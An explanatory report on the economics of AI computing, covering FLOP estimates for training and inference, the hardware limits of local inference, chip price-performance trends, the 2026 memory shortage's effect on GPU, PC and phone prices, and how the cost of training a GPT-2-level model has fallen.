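# The falling cost of training and running AI models, and the move to local inference on consumer hardware

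## What it takes to train and to run a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, and most people use them over the internet, sending a question to a data centre where specialised chips compute the answer. Since 2023 people have also been able to download smaller models and run them on a gaming PC, a laptop or, for the smallest, a phone. These smaller models have improved quickly, while the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen. A few quantities explain both developments.

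### Parameters, tokens, training and inference

A language model contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to the next layer. Each connection between units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "parameters" for the weights plus a few other numbers that the model learns from data, though most people use the two words interchangeably. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in July 2024, has 8 billion parameters.

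A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies with the text and the method of splitting it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of 16.2 billion words that came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.71 words per token. A 400-word page is therefore about 550 tokens.

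Training sets the parameters. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction for each next token with the token that follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for the largest models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task or style of answering. It usually needs less computing and much more human labour.

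Inference happens after training, whenever somebody uses the model. The parameters no longer change. The model computes one token, adds it to the text, and computes the next token from the longer text.

The developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but every use adds an inference cost. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, observed that the total cost of running language models had grown to match, and in some cases exceed, the initial cost of training them. Reasoning models raise the running cost further because they write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and each step uses tokens.

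A developer can keep a model's parameters private and sell access to the model, or publish them, which makes it an open-weight model. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, a term that most people reserve for releases that also include things like the training code and data, with the freedom to modify and share them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of the training run and pays only for inference. Local inference, meaning inference on the user's own machine, depends on open-weight models because hardly anyone could train a capable model from scratch at home.

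### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Kaplan and colleagues set out two approximations that the field still relies on:

- training a model takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens, in FLOP;
- generating one token takes about 2 × active parameters, in FLOP.

Inference takes 2 FLOP per weight for each token because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. *CWM* (2025), the technical paper on an open-weight coding model, explains where the 6 for training comes from. A training step starts with the same forward calculation as inference, at 2 FLOP per weight. A backward pass then calculates how the error would change with each weight and with each layer's inputs. These two calculations are each about as big as the forward one, so together they add 4. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for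 research on how models improve with scale, still uses the factor of 6.

The distinction between active and total parameters matters only for some models. In a dense model, every parameter is used for every token. A mixture-of-experts model is split into parts and sends each token through only a few of them, so most parameters are not used for any given token. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the work per query depends on active parameters, while storage depends on total parameters. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B stores about 120 billion parameters and uses at most 20 billion for any one token. The training rule also uses the active parameter count for such models.

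For a dense model with 8 billion parameters, generating one token takes 2 × 8 billion, or 16 billion, FLOP, and a 500-token answer takes 8 trillion. If the model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a recent model of this size, the rule gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³, FLOP for training. Generating 90 billion such answers would take the same amount of computation.

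Dividing one rule by the other shows that training a dense model of any size takes as much arithmetic as using it to generate three times as many tokens as its training text contained. A popular service can generate more tokens than that, though a single household never will.

Frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) take far more computation to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 700 times as much as in the 8-billion-parameter example.

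Both rules ignore most of the work of attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. This work grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it stays small as long as the text is much shorter than 12 times the model's width, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent one token. A width of 4,096 is common at 8 billion parameters, so attention takes as much computation as everything else at roughly 49,000 tokens. This hardly matters for a chat, but the rules give too low a figure for a model working through a long report or a large body of code.

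### Three limits of a machine

FLOP measure the amount of computation a task requires. Three properties of the hardware determine whether a machine can do that computation and how long it takes: computing speed (FLOP per second), memory capacity (how many bytes the memory holds) and memory bandwidth (how many bytes per second the chip can read from memory).

To run a model, a machine needs enough memory to hold its parameters. Developers commonly publish these at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB. Quantisation, which stores the parameters in fewer bits, can reduce this to a little over 4 GB. The machine also needs memory for the KV cache, which stores what the model has computed about the text so far.

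Bandwidth usually decides how fast the answer appears. To generate one token the chip has to read every active parameter out of memory, and for the next token it has to read them all again. Erdil gives a formula for the simplest case: one chip, a dense model and a short text. With a single user, the time per token is the larger of

- the size of the parameters in bytes ÷ memory bandwidth, and
- 2 × parameters ÷ computing speed.

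The chip can read the parameters and do the arithmetic at the same time, so only the slower of the two limits its speed. Apple's M4 Max, a high-end laptop and desktop chip, reads about 546 GB per second. At 16 GB, one pass over the parameters takes 29 milliseconds, which caps the speed at around 34 tokens per second. If the chip also does 20 trillion FLOP per second, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.8 milliseconds, and the calculating units are idle about 97% of the time. Doubling their speed would therefore not speed up generation, but shrinking the parameters to a quarter of their size would make it nearly four times as fast.

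This imbalance is large enough that cost studies account for it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), which calculates the combined cost of training and inference, assumes that training and prompt processing each use 50% of a chip's arithmetic speed, while generation uses 1%. The tokens of a prompt all arrive together, so the chip can process many of them each time it reads the parameters, and computing speed becomes the limit. On a home machine, computing speed therefore mostly determines how long the user waits for the first word, and memory bandwidth determines how quickly the rest follow.

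Data centres get around the bandwidth limit by batching, which means serving many users' requests at once so that they share each reading of the parameters. With the numbers above, Erdil's formula gives a best batch size of about 37 requests. Up to that size, the chip handles each extra request in time it would otherwise spend idle. A laptop running a chat for one person has a batch of one, so it can't share each reading among several requests.

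Consumer hardware comes in three main kinds, and each makes a different trade among these limits.

- A gaming graphics card pairs a very fast processor with a small, fast memory of its own: 24 GB on Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 32 GB on the RTX 5090, which Epoch AI listed at under $2,500 in 2025.
- A laptop or desktop with shared memory lets the main processor and the graphics processor use one pool, which is slower than a top gaming card's memory but can be much larger, as with the 128 GB M4 Max machine on which, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues' account, a 4-bit gpt-oss-120B fits.
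- A phone has far less memory, which the model must share with everything else on the device, and often a neural processor, a block of circuitry that does neural-network arithmetic on little power.

The 8-billion-parameter model fits on either gaming card at 16 bits. On most phones it fits only if quantised, and even then it takes up a good part of the memory.

### Three costs that readers confuse

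"The cost of AI" can mean at least three things, and a headline about one of them is often misread as news about another.

Only a few companies pay to train the newest frontier models. Epoch AI estimates the cost from the wear on the chips, servers and networking equipment during the final training run, plus the electricity. The estimate excludes staff salaries and earlier experimental runs.

Another measure is the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability. The analyst picks a standard, such as the performance of a well-known model from two years ago, and asks what it takes today to train a model or buy an answer of that quality.

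Running a model at home also requires a machine with enough memory, and the machine's price depends heavily on the market for memory chips.

Training frontier models is getting more expensive, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A fixed level of ability is getting cheaper, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) found for the price of running models. Phones and PCs, however, are getting more expensive. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, August 2026), from the market researcher IDC, forecasts an average phone price of $581 for the year and attributes the increase to a memory shortage. IDC expects PC prices to rise in 2026 for the same reason, and its latest forecast has phone prices rising again in 2027, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*.

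Each unit of computing costs less than it used to, but frontier developers spend the savings, and much more, on larger training runs. A buyer in 2026 can pay more for a PC than a year earlier and still get better answers from it, because the models that fit on it have improved.

### Benchmarks

Most of the evidence uses a benchmark to measure "a fixed level of ability". A benchmark is a standard set of scored tasks that researchers give to many models to compare them. A typical one, MMLU-Pro, has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects. Most have ten possible answers, so guessing earns about 10%. In Epoch AI's collection of results, Llama 3.1-8B scores 48% and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 87%.

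One way to measure progress is to hold a benchmark score fixed and compare how much computing, memory or money it required on different dates. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a frontier model when it came out in May 2024, scores 74% on MMLU-Pro, the same as an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released in May 2025.

A benchmark score overstates what a model can do if the benchmark's questions were in its training data, a problem researchers call data contamination. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models, the kind that can run on home hardware, are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so in real use these models may trail the frontier by more than their scores suggest.

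Models with equal scores can also need different amounts of computation per answer. Unlike GPT-4o, DeepSeek's small model is a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before it answers. By the second FLOP rule, the number of FLOPs per answer is about 2 × active parameters × tokens generated. A model with a tenth of the active parameters that writes ten times as many tokens therefore does the same amount of arithmetic, though it needs much less memory.

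## How much computing a dollar of hardware buys

The FLOP rules estimate how much arithmetic a task needs. The cost of that arithmetic depends first on the chip that does it. Researchers track price-performance, which is computing speed per dollar of hardware, usually adjusted for inflation. It was still improving fast for data-centre chips at the end of 2025, but for somebody buying a top graphics card in late 2026 it has fallen sharply, in large part because of a shortage of memory chips.

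### The long trend in graphics cards

Graphics cards draw images by doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is also most of what a neural network needs. In 2022 Epoch AI merged two older datasets into a list of 470 cards that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each card's speed on 32-bit numbers by its price and fitted a line through the results. Floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew about 33% a year.

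The price-performance of cards that machine-learning researchers commonly used improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but this estimate is based on only 26 cards and its interval (1.54 to 3.13 years) includes the figure for all cards. Epoch AI also suspected that laboratories had started spending more on better cards, which would speed up this trend without any change in the hardware on offer. The cards with the best price-performance each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years. Epoch AI settled on about 2.5 years as the best description of the whole period and called 2 years too aggressive.

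### Data-centre chips since 2023

AI companies now mostly buy chips that never go into a gaming PC. In a 2026 estimate Epoch AI looked at 24 of these and weighted them by how much money buyers spent on each. For every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 it calculated:

- performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold), with both sums taken over all the chip types.

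A chip that offers wonderful value but hardly sells therefore barely moves the average.

"Performance" here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, which adjusts for chips doing more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Both equal about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. At $26,000, Epoch AI's figure for the H100's price in 2025, that is 0.61 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar.

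In constant 2025 dollars, a dollar spent on these chips bought an average of about 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 trillion by the last quarter of 2025. A fitted exponential gives growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling time of 1.7 years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower rate, about 40% a year, because performance per dollar barely moved for the first year and a half and then rose sharply.

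Epoch AI's figures for each chip can be used to track computing per dollar by quarter. The averages below are relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, which is set to 1. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
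| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, the average performance per dollar of hardware grew about 6% a year. Buyers were mostly getting H100s, whose price fell only slightly. Some of the money also went to the H20, a slower Nvidia chip for the Chinese market that gives about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, the average for the second quarter of 2024 would have been 1.05. Blackwell chips then arrived with 1.7 to 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the average roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to them.

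Three years of data spanning one major change of chip generation is a short basis for a trend, and the data end when that change is nearly complete. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, making it about 37 times as cost-effective. That is an average improvement of 49% a year over nine years, the same as the three-year rate, which gives the trend some support.

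The 33% and 49% figures are not directly comparable, so the difference between them does not show an acceleration. The older figure covers ordinary gaming cards as well as AI chips, and it counts only 32-bit arithmetic, so it misses much of the gain from dedicated circuits for shorter numbers.

Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on the chips' specification sheets. Real speeds depend on the software, the model, the networking between chips and the memory bandwidth. The prices cover only the chip or its module, not the rest of the server, electricity or cooling. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a widely used chart that draws on Epoch AI's hardware data, also leaves out electricity and cooling.

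Epoch AI also had to price chips differently depending on the seller. Nvidia sells to outside customers, so the figures for its chips use the market price, which includes Nvidia's high profit margin. Google and Amazon built chips mainly for their own data centres during these years, so the figures for theirs use roughly what the two companies paid their manufacturers. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on the scale above, compared with 2.33 for the GB300, but no outside buyer could have bought a TPU v6e at the price used here.

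This distorts comparisons between chips much more than it distorts the trend. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 lowers the average for the last quarter only from 2.32 to 2.18. The average for Nvidia's chips alone also rose about 46% a year, from 0.75 in early 2023 (A100 and H100) to 2.13 in late 2025 (H100, GB200 and GB300).

These figures cover only chips sold before 2026. Epoch AI ended the series there because its sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete, so the figures don't show how this year's memory prices have affected the cost of AI chips.

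### Graphics cards and desktops for the home

FLOP per dollar is a poor guide for running a model at home, because memory capacity and bandwidth are usually the tighter limits. Dollars per gigabyte of memory and dollars per gigabyte per second of bandwidth are more useful measures.

The table gives both for Nvidia's last three top gaming cards and for the Mac Studio, a small Apple desktop with shared memory. The launch figures for the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 come from Tech4Gamers' *RTX 5090 Vs RTX 4090*, and Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page confirms the RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory. Apple lists the M5 Ultra, the Mac Studio's fastest chip, with up to 512 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second.

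| Machine and date of price | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | $ per GB | $ per GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, launch, September 2020 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | $1,499 | $62 | $1.60 |
| RTX 4090, launch, October 2022 | 24 GB | 1,010 GB/s | $1,599 | $67 | $1.58 |
| RTX 5090, launch, January 2025 | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | $1,999 | $62 | $1.12 |
| RTX 5090, shop price, November 2026 | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | $6,599 | $206 | $3.69 |
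| Mac Studio M3 Ultra, launch, 2025 | 96 GB | 819 GB/s | $3,999 | $42 | $4.88 |
| Mac Studio M5 Ultra, September 2026 | 96 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $5,499 | $57 | $4.58 |
| Mac Studio M5 Ultra, November 2026 | 256 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $10,799 | $42 | $9.00 |
| Mac Studio M5 Ultra, October 2026 | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $22,299 | $44 | $18.58 |

The Mac Studio prices buy a whole computer, while a graphics card still needs a PC around it.

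The $6,599 is the lowest price on 15 November at Newegg, a large American online shop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Most of the rise is recent. Some shops once sold the card for less than $2,000. An ordinary version cost $5,090 by the start of September 2026, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026), and the price rose by about another $1,500 in the next eleven weeks.

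Connor (2026), in *GPU prices are now 28% above MSRP on average*, reported that in ten countries at the start of September, the average graphics card cost 28% more than the manufacturer's list price, while the RTX 5090 cost 136% more. Supplies of the RTX 5090 have been very tight, and its 32 GB of memory makes it attractive to people who run AI models, though it is hard to tell how much of the demand comes from them.

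Price increases have been catching up with cheaper graphics cards. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which uses the lowest in-stock price in each of ten countries, found on 2 November that card prices had risen 35% in three months. In the United States, the entry-level RTX 5050 went from $310 to $420 in one month, though the rise was much smaller in most other countries.

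Nvidia no longer makes the RTX 3090 or 4090, so people mostly buy them second-hand, which only partly protects them from price increases. *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* (Murtaza, 2026) reports the increase over a six-week period before late September. Two powerful models, Nvidia's RTX 5080 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX, rose by 27%.

The starting price of the Ultra version of Apple's Mac Studio rose from $3,999 in 2025 to $5,499, RedShark News reported. GamerTech's *Apple's Mac Studio Gets M5 Max and M5 Ultra Chips* lists 96 GB of memory at that price. Because the new chip reads memory nearly 50% faster, a dollar buys slightly more memory bandwidth than it did a year earlier.

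The price of extra memory has risen the most. In 2025, upgrading a Mac Studio from 96 GB to 512 GB cost $4,000, or about $10 per added gigabyte. In March 2026, Apple stopped offering 512 GB and raised the price of upgrading from 96 GB to 256 GB from $1,600 to $2,000, as MacRumors reported at the time. The 512 GB option returned on 28 October in a machine that starts at $22,299, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299* (2026). The upgrade from 96 GB to 512 GB now costs $15,500, which TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* calculates is about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as in 2025.

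An M5 Ultra machine with 512 GB of memory costs $701 more than two with 256 GB each (Udinmwen, 2026, *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model*). A buyer can connect the two smaller machines, but a model split between them has to pass data over a cable far slower than either machine's own memory.

The Mac Studio is a cheaper way to get a lot of memory than the RTX 5090. Reaching 96 GB takes three RTX 5090s, which cost $19,797 at the November price before the rest of the PC, while the Mac costs $5,499. The cards are much faster, though, and a buyer who needs only 32 GB gets more bandwidth per dollar from a single RTX 5090 than from any Mac Studio in the table, even at more than three times the card's launch price.

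### The 2026 memory shortage

Phones, PCs and AI servers use two kinds of memory chip. DRAM is fast working memory that holds a model while it runs, and NAND is flash storage that keeps files when the power is off. A few large manufacturers make most of both.

In December 2025 IDC attributed the shortage mainly to those manufacturers moving production from the ordinary memory in phones and PCs to more profitable kinds for AI data centres, especially high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI chip. An AI server also needs far more memory than a phone or a laptop. According to Gangwar's summary of IDC's December 2026 forecast, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity.

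Prices rose quickly once supplies ran short. In February 2026 the market researcher TrendForce forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise 90–95% in the first quarter, as 3DTested reported. It had earlier forecast a rise of 55–60%.

IDC now expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. It expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and PC shipments by 13.9%. It expects further drops of more than 11% in both markets in 2027, which would leave PC shipments at their lowest since 2005.

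In August, Popal and colleagues expected phone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026. The outlook for the year has since improved slightly, even though IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported the steepest quarterly fall on record. Over the same months, IDC cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones.

The rise in the average phone price overstates how much more a buyer pays for a given phone. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) notes that the average goes up when cheap models disappear, even if every other model's price stays the same. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones under $200 in 2025, about 42% of the total. IDC expects them to ship 180 million in 2027, or 19%.

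IDC's figures imply an average phone price of about $455 in 2025. If phones under $200 sold for $130 on average that year and all prices then stayed the same, the change in the mix alone would lift the average to about $585 by 2027, accounting for more than half of the forecast rise to $682. This rough estimate somewhat exaggerates the effect, since a phone whose price rises from $190 to $220 also leaves the under-$200 group. IDC expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10–30%.

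Hunt (2026) reported in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that memory costs are also pushing affordable PCs out of the market and that analysts don't expect sales to rebound even if demand for AI cools. IDC advises shoppers this December to buy soon, while some shops still sell laptops with 16 GB of memory for under $500.

### Devices with less memory

A manufacturer can also keep the price of a device steady and put less memory in it. IDC predicted this in February 2026. A phone that would have shipped with 12 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage a year earlier might now come with 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price, and IDC expected basic PCs to follow.

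There is less evidence that manufacturers are reducing memory than that they are raising prices. An engineer who builds AI models for phones wrote in *Mobile AI is different* (2026) that the amount of memory in phones is falling, and that Google's Pixel 11 Pro, for example, has less than the Pixel 10 Pro. This is a single example from a developer's blog post, and Google's specification sheets would be better evidence. Apple kept the standard memory of both Mac Studio versions unchanged this year, at 36 GB and 96 GB, but raised their prices.

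A cut in phone memory would affect local AI more than the drop in total memory suggests. The operating system needs about as much as before, so when a phone goes from 12 to 8 GB, most of the loss comes out of what a model could have used. The same engineer says an app on an 8 GB phone can reliably use only about 2 GB, because the phone shuts down apps that take too much.

### The trend for buyers at home

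Growth in computing per dollar had slowed for top gaming cards before the shortage. The RTX 3090 offered about 24 billion FLOP per second per dollar at its launch price, counting 32-bit arithmetic as in Epoch AI's 2022 study. The RTX 4090 offered 52 billion two years later, well ahead of the long-term trend. The RTX 5090 launched two years and three months after that and also offered 52 billion.

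Nvidia's advertising makes the improvement from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 look larger than it is. The company lists 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second for the 5090, about 2.5 times the 1,321 trillion for the 4090, but the newer figure counts operations on 4-bit numbers and the older one counts operations on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying each figure by its number of bits, as Epoch AI does, reduces the gain to 27%, while the launch price rose by 25%.

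Memory capacity and bandwidth matter most for running a model at home, and neither really followed the fast trend on these cards, even at list prices. Memory capacity per dollar didn't improve, with all three cards costing between $62 and $67 per gigabyte at launch. A dollar bought about 43% more bandwidth in January 2025 than in September 2020, or roughly 9% more each year, well below the 33% a year in the old trend for graphics cards and the 49% for data-centre chips.

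After the price rises, the RTX 5090 costs $6,599 and gives about 16 billion FLOP per second per dollar, less than the RTX 3090 gave in 2020. Inflation explains only part of the drop, because US consumer prices have risen since 2020 by much less than the roughly 50% needed to close the gap.

At the old improvement rate of 33% a year, the 35% price rise that TechSpot found across ordinary graphics cards cancels about 13 months of progress. The RTX 5090's price rise cancels more than four years.

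Apple's desktops are an exception for raw computing speed. According to GamerTech, Apple claims the M5 Ultra has up to 4.3 times the AI computing speed of the M3 Ultra. Even half that speed would outweigh a 38% price increase. Buyers should notice the gain mainly when the machine processes a long prompt, since the speed of generating the answer still depends on memory bandwidth, which costs about the same per unit as last year.

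The long trend may well resume for home buyers once memory is plentiful again, since the shortage doesn't stop engineers from designing better chips. IDC expects memory supply to stay limited through 2027 because new factory capacity will go to AI and servers first, and it expects relief only in the second half of 2028. Industry sources in other reports that Gangwar cites expect the shortage to end as late as 2029 or 2030.

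## The falling cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper partly because chips get cheaper. The rest of the saving comes from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and training data that let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019, is a good example for separating the two effects because a programmer has since trained a slightly better model from scratch and published the code.

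### GPT-2 in 2019 and 2026

The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) puts the cost of training it at about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. On 29 January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used nanochat, his open-source program for training small language models, to train a model that beat it. The run took 3.04 hours on a server with eight H100 chips, which rents for about $24 an hour, so it cost about $73.

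Karpathy's model scored 0.2585 on CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks, just above GPT-2's 0.2565. The cost of training a model to this level fell by a factor of about 590, which Karpathy rounds to 600. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy calculates that the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year for seven years.

The record kept falling for at least another six weeks. nanochat's *Leaderboard* describes the runs up to 9 March, and RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists one more. The costs below assume $24 an hour.

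| Date (2026) | Hours | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | More text per training step |
| Early March | 2.02 | $48 | New dataset |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an automated research program |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | More changes from automated research |

At $40, the run costs about 1,100 times less than it did in 2019. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), the project's front page, lists a cost of about $15 for the 2.02-hour run on a spot machine, which the provider can take back at short notice.

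### Cheaper computing and less computing

Breaking down the 600-fold fall requires knowing how much hardware OpenAI used. It was probably 32 TPU v3 devices with four chips each, or 128 chips in total, though Karpathy writes of 32 "chips". Google's 2019 price of $8 an hour was for a whole device, which has eight processor cores. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists 256 TPU cores for GPT-2's training, which is exactly the number in 32 devices.

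The two runs can be compared by the most arithmetic their chips could have done in the time:

- 2019: 128 chips × 123 trillion FLOP per second × 168 hours = 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 2.2 × 10¹⁷ per dollar;
- January 2026: 8 chips × 990 trillion FLOP per second × 3.04 hours = 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ per dollar.

A dollar therefore rented about 5.4 times as much computing in 2026, and the run needed about 1/110 as much, so most of the saving came from the drop in computing required. The computing a dollar rented grew by about 27% a year on this measure, while the amount required halved each year.

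If OpenAI used only 32 chips, a dollar bought 21 times as much computing and the run needed just 27 times less computing. Computing per dollar would then have grown 55% a year, well above Epoch AI's long-term trend of 33% for graphics cards. With 128 chips, the growth is about 32% a year after inflation. That is close to the trend, which is another reason to prefer the 128-chip figure.

The factor of 110 also includes any time the chips spent waiting. Karpathy's run did 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of useful arithmetic, half of what its chips could have done. If the 2019 run used only a quarter of its chips' peak capacity, the useful arithmetic fell by a factor of about 55, and better software for keeping chips busy accounts for the remaining factor of two.

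Most of the gain in the NanoGPT speedruns, a similar contest from which Karpathy took many of his improvements, came from doing less arithmetic. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* uses AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record and finds that these fell nearly in step with training time. Running the same arithmetic faster played a fairly minor role.

### The changes that saved computing

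Karpathy attributes the fall in cost to hardware, software, training methods and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. One of the bigger changes in method is the optimiser, the rule that adjusts each parameter based on the measured error. The common choice, Adam, scales each parameter's adjustment by that parameter's own history. The nanochat project uses a newer rule called Muon for its large grids of weights. Muon computes the adjustment for a whole grid together and evens it out, so that a few strong patterns in the error don't outweigh the weaker ones.

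One change to the architecture saves arithmetic by letting each token draw on only the last 1,024 tokens, instead of 2,048, in three out of every four layers. Another adds about 150 million parameters in lookup tables. The program only has to look up the entry for each token, so these parameters add capacity with almost no extra FLOP.

Switching to 8-bit arithmetic improved the record by only 4%, even though it doubles an H100's peak speed. The lower precision made each training step slightly less effective, and the switch didn't apply to every part of the model. Doubling the amount of text per training step, to about a million tokens, saved another 5%.

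Better data made the largest difference. Karpathy had been training on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. Replacing it with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, which accounted for about half of the improvement since January (on a logarithmic scale). He had already tried several other datasets, and all of them made the results worse.

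All the changes behind the 9 March record came from a program that ran experiments by itself on a 12-layer model. They also worked on the 24-layer model that competes with GPT-2, though Karpathy warned in his notes on the January run that settings tuned on small models can be wrong for larger ones.

Small differences between records don't mean much, because CORE scores are noisy. Karpathy ran the early-March recipe seven times and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268. The average was just above GPT-2's score, but three of the seven runs fell below it. The 9 March recipe beats GPT-2's score by a wider margin on average, scoring a mean of 0.269 over five runs.

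### Costs that the $73 leaves out

The $73 covers one successful run, but not the failed ideas, the many test runs or anybody's working time. The $43,000 for GPT-2 leaves out OpenAI's research too, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But Karpathy could start from seven years of published research that OpenAI didn't have. It has therefore become cheaper to repeat a known result, but a company trying to build something new can't expect to pay so little.

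The bill also leaves out the cost of preparing the data. To make FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, grade a sample of web pages for educational value. It then trained a small classifier on those grades and ran it over 15 trillion tokens of web text. That last step alone took 6,000 H100 hours, or $18,000 at the $3 per chip-hour that Karpathy pays. By the FLOP rule, training Llama 3 70B took roughly 150,000 times as much arithmetic as the nanochat run.

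Better data is still a real part of the gain. Hugging Face paid for the filtering once, and anyone can now download the result, which saves hobbyists and small companies money. But knowing about Muon would not have been enough for someone in 2019 to train GPT-2 with a few hundred dollars' worth of computing.

GPT-2's level of ability is also very low. Karpathy compares talking to a model of this size to talking to a kindergartener. Training Grok 4 took more than 10 million times as much arithmetic, spread over a huge number of chips that had to exchange data constantly. A run that fits in a single server avoids the difficulty of coordinating so many chips.

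OpenAI also did not design GPT-2 to reach a particular benchmark score as cheaply as possible. Researchers at the time knew much less about how to balance a model's size against the amount of training text, so part of the 600-fold fall in cost comes from correcting early choices that turned out to be wasteful.

### Better data against better models

Patel and Han (2026) avoid some of these problems with a controlled experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model, and the datasets range from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit to large, heavily filtered collections. Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and tested them on ten fairly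 easy benchmarks.

Over six years, better data cut the computing needed at that size by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. That is close to the twofold yearly saving in the GPT-2 case, which involved a training run of similar size.

Patel and Han doubt that data matters as much for large models as for small ones. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully selected training data. A large model can absorb nearly everything useful, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times. Patel and Han also argue that newer model designs were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP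 measures almost none of this benefit.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains from better algorithms depend strongly on scale. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and found that these explained less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold.

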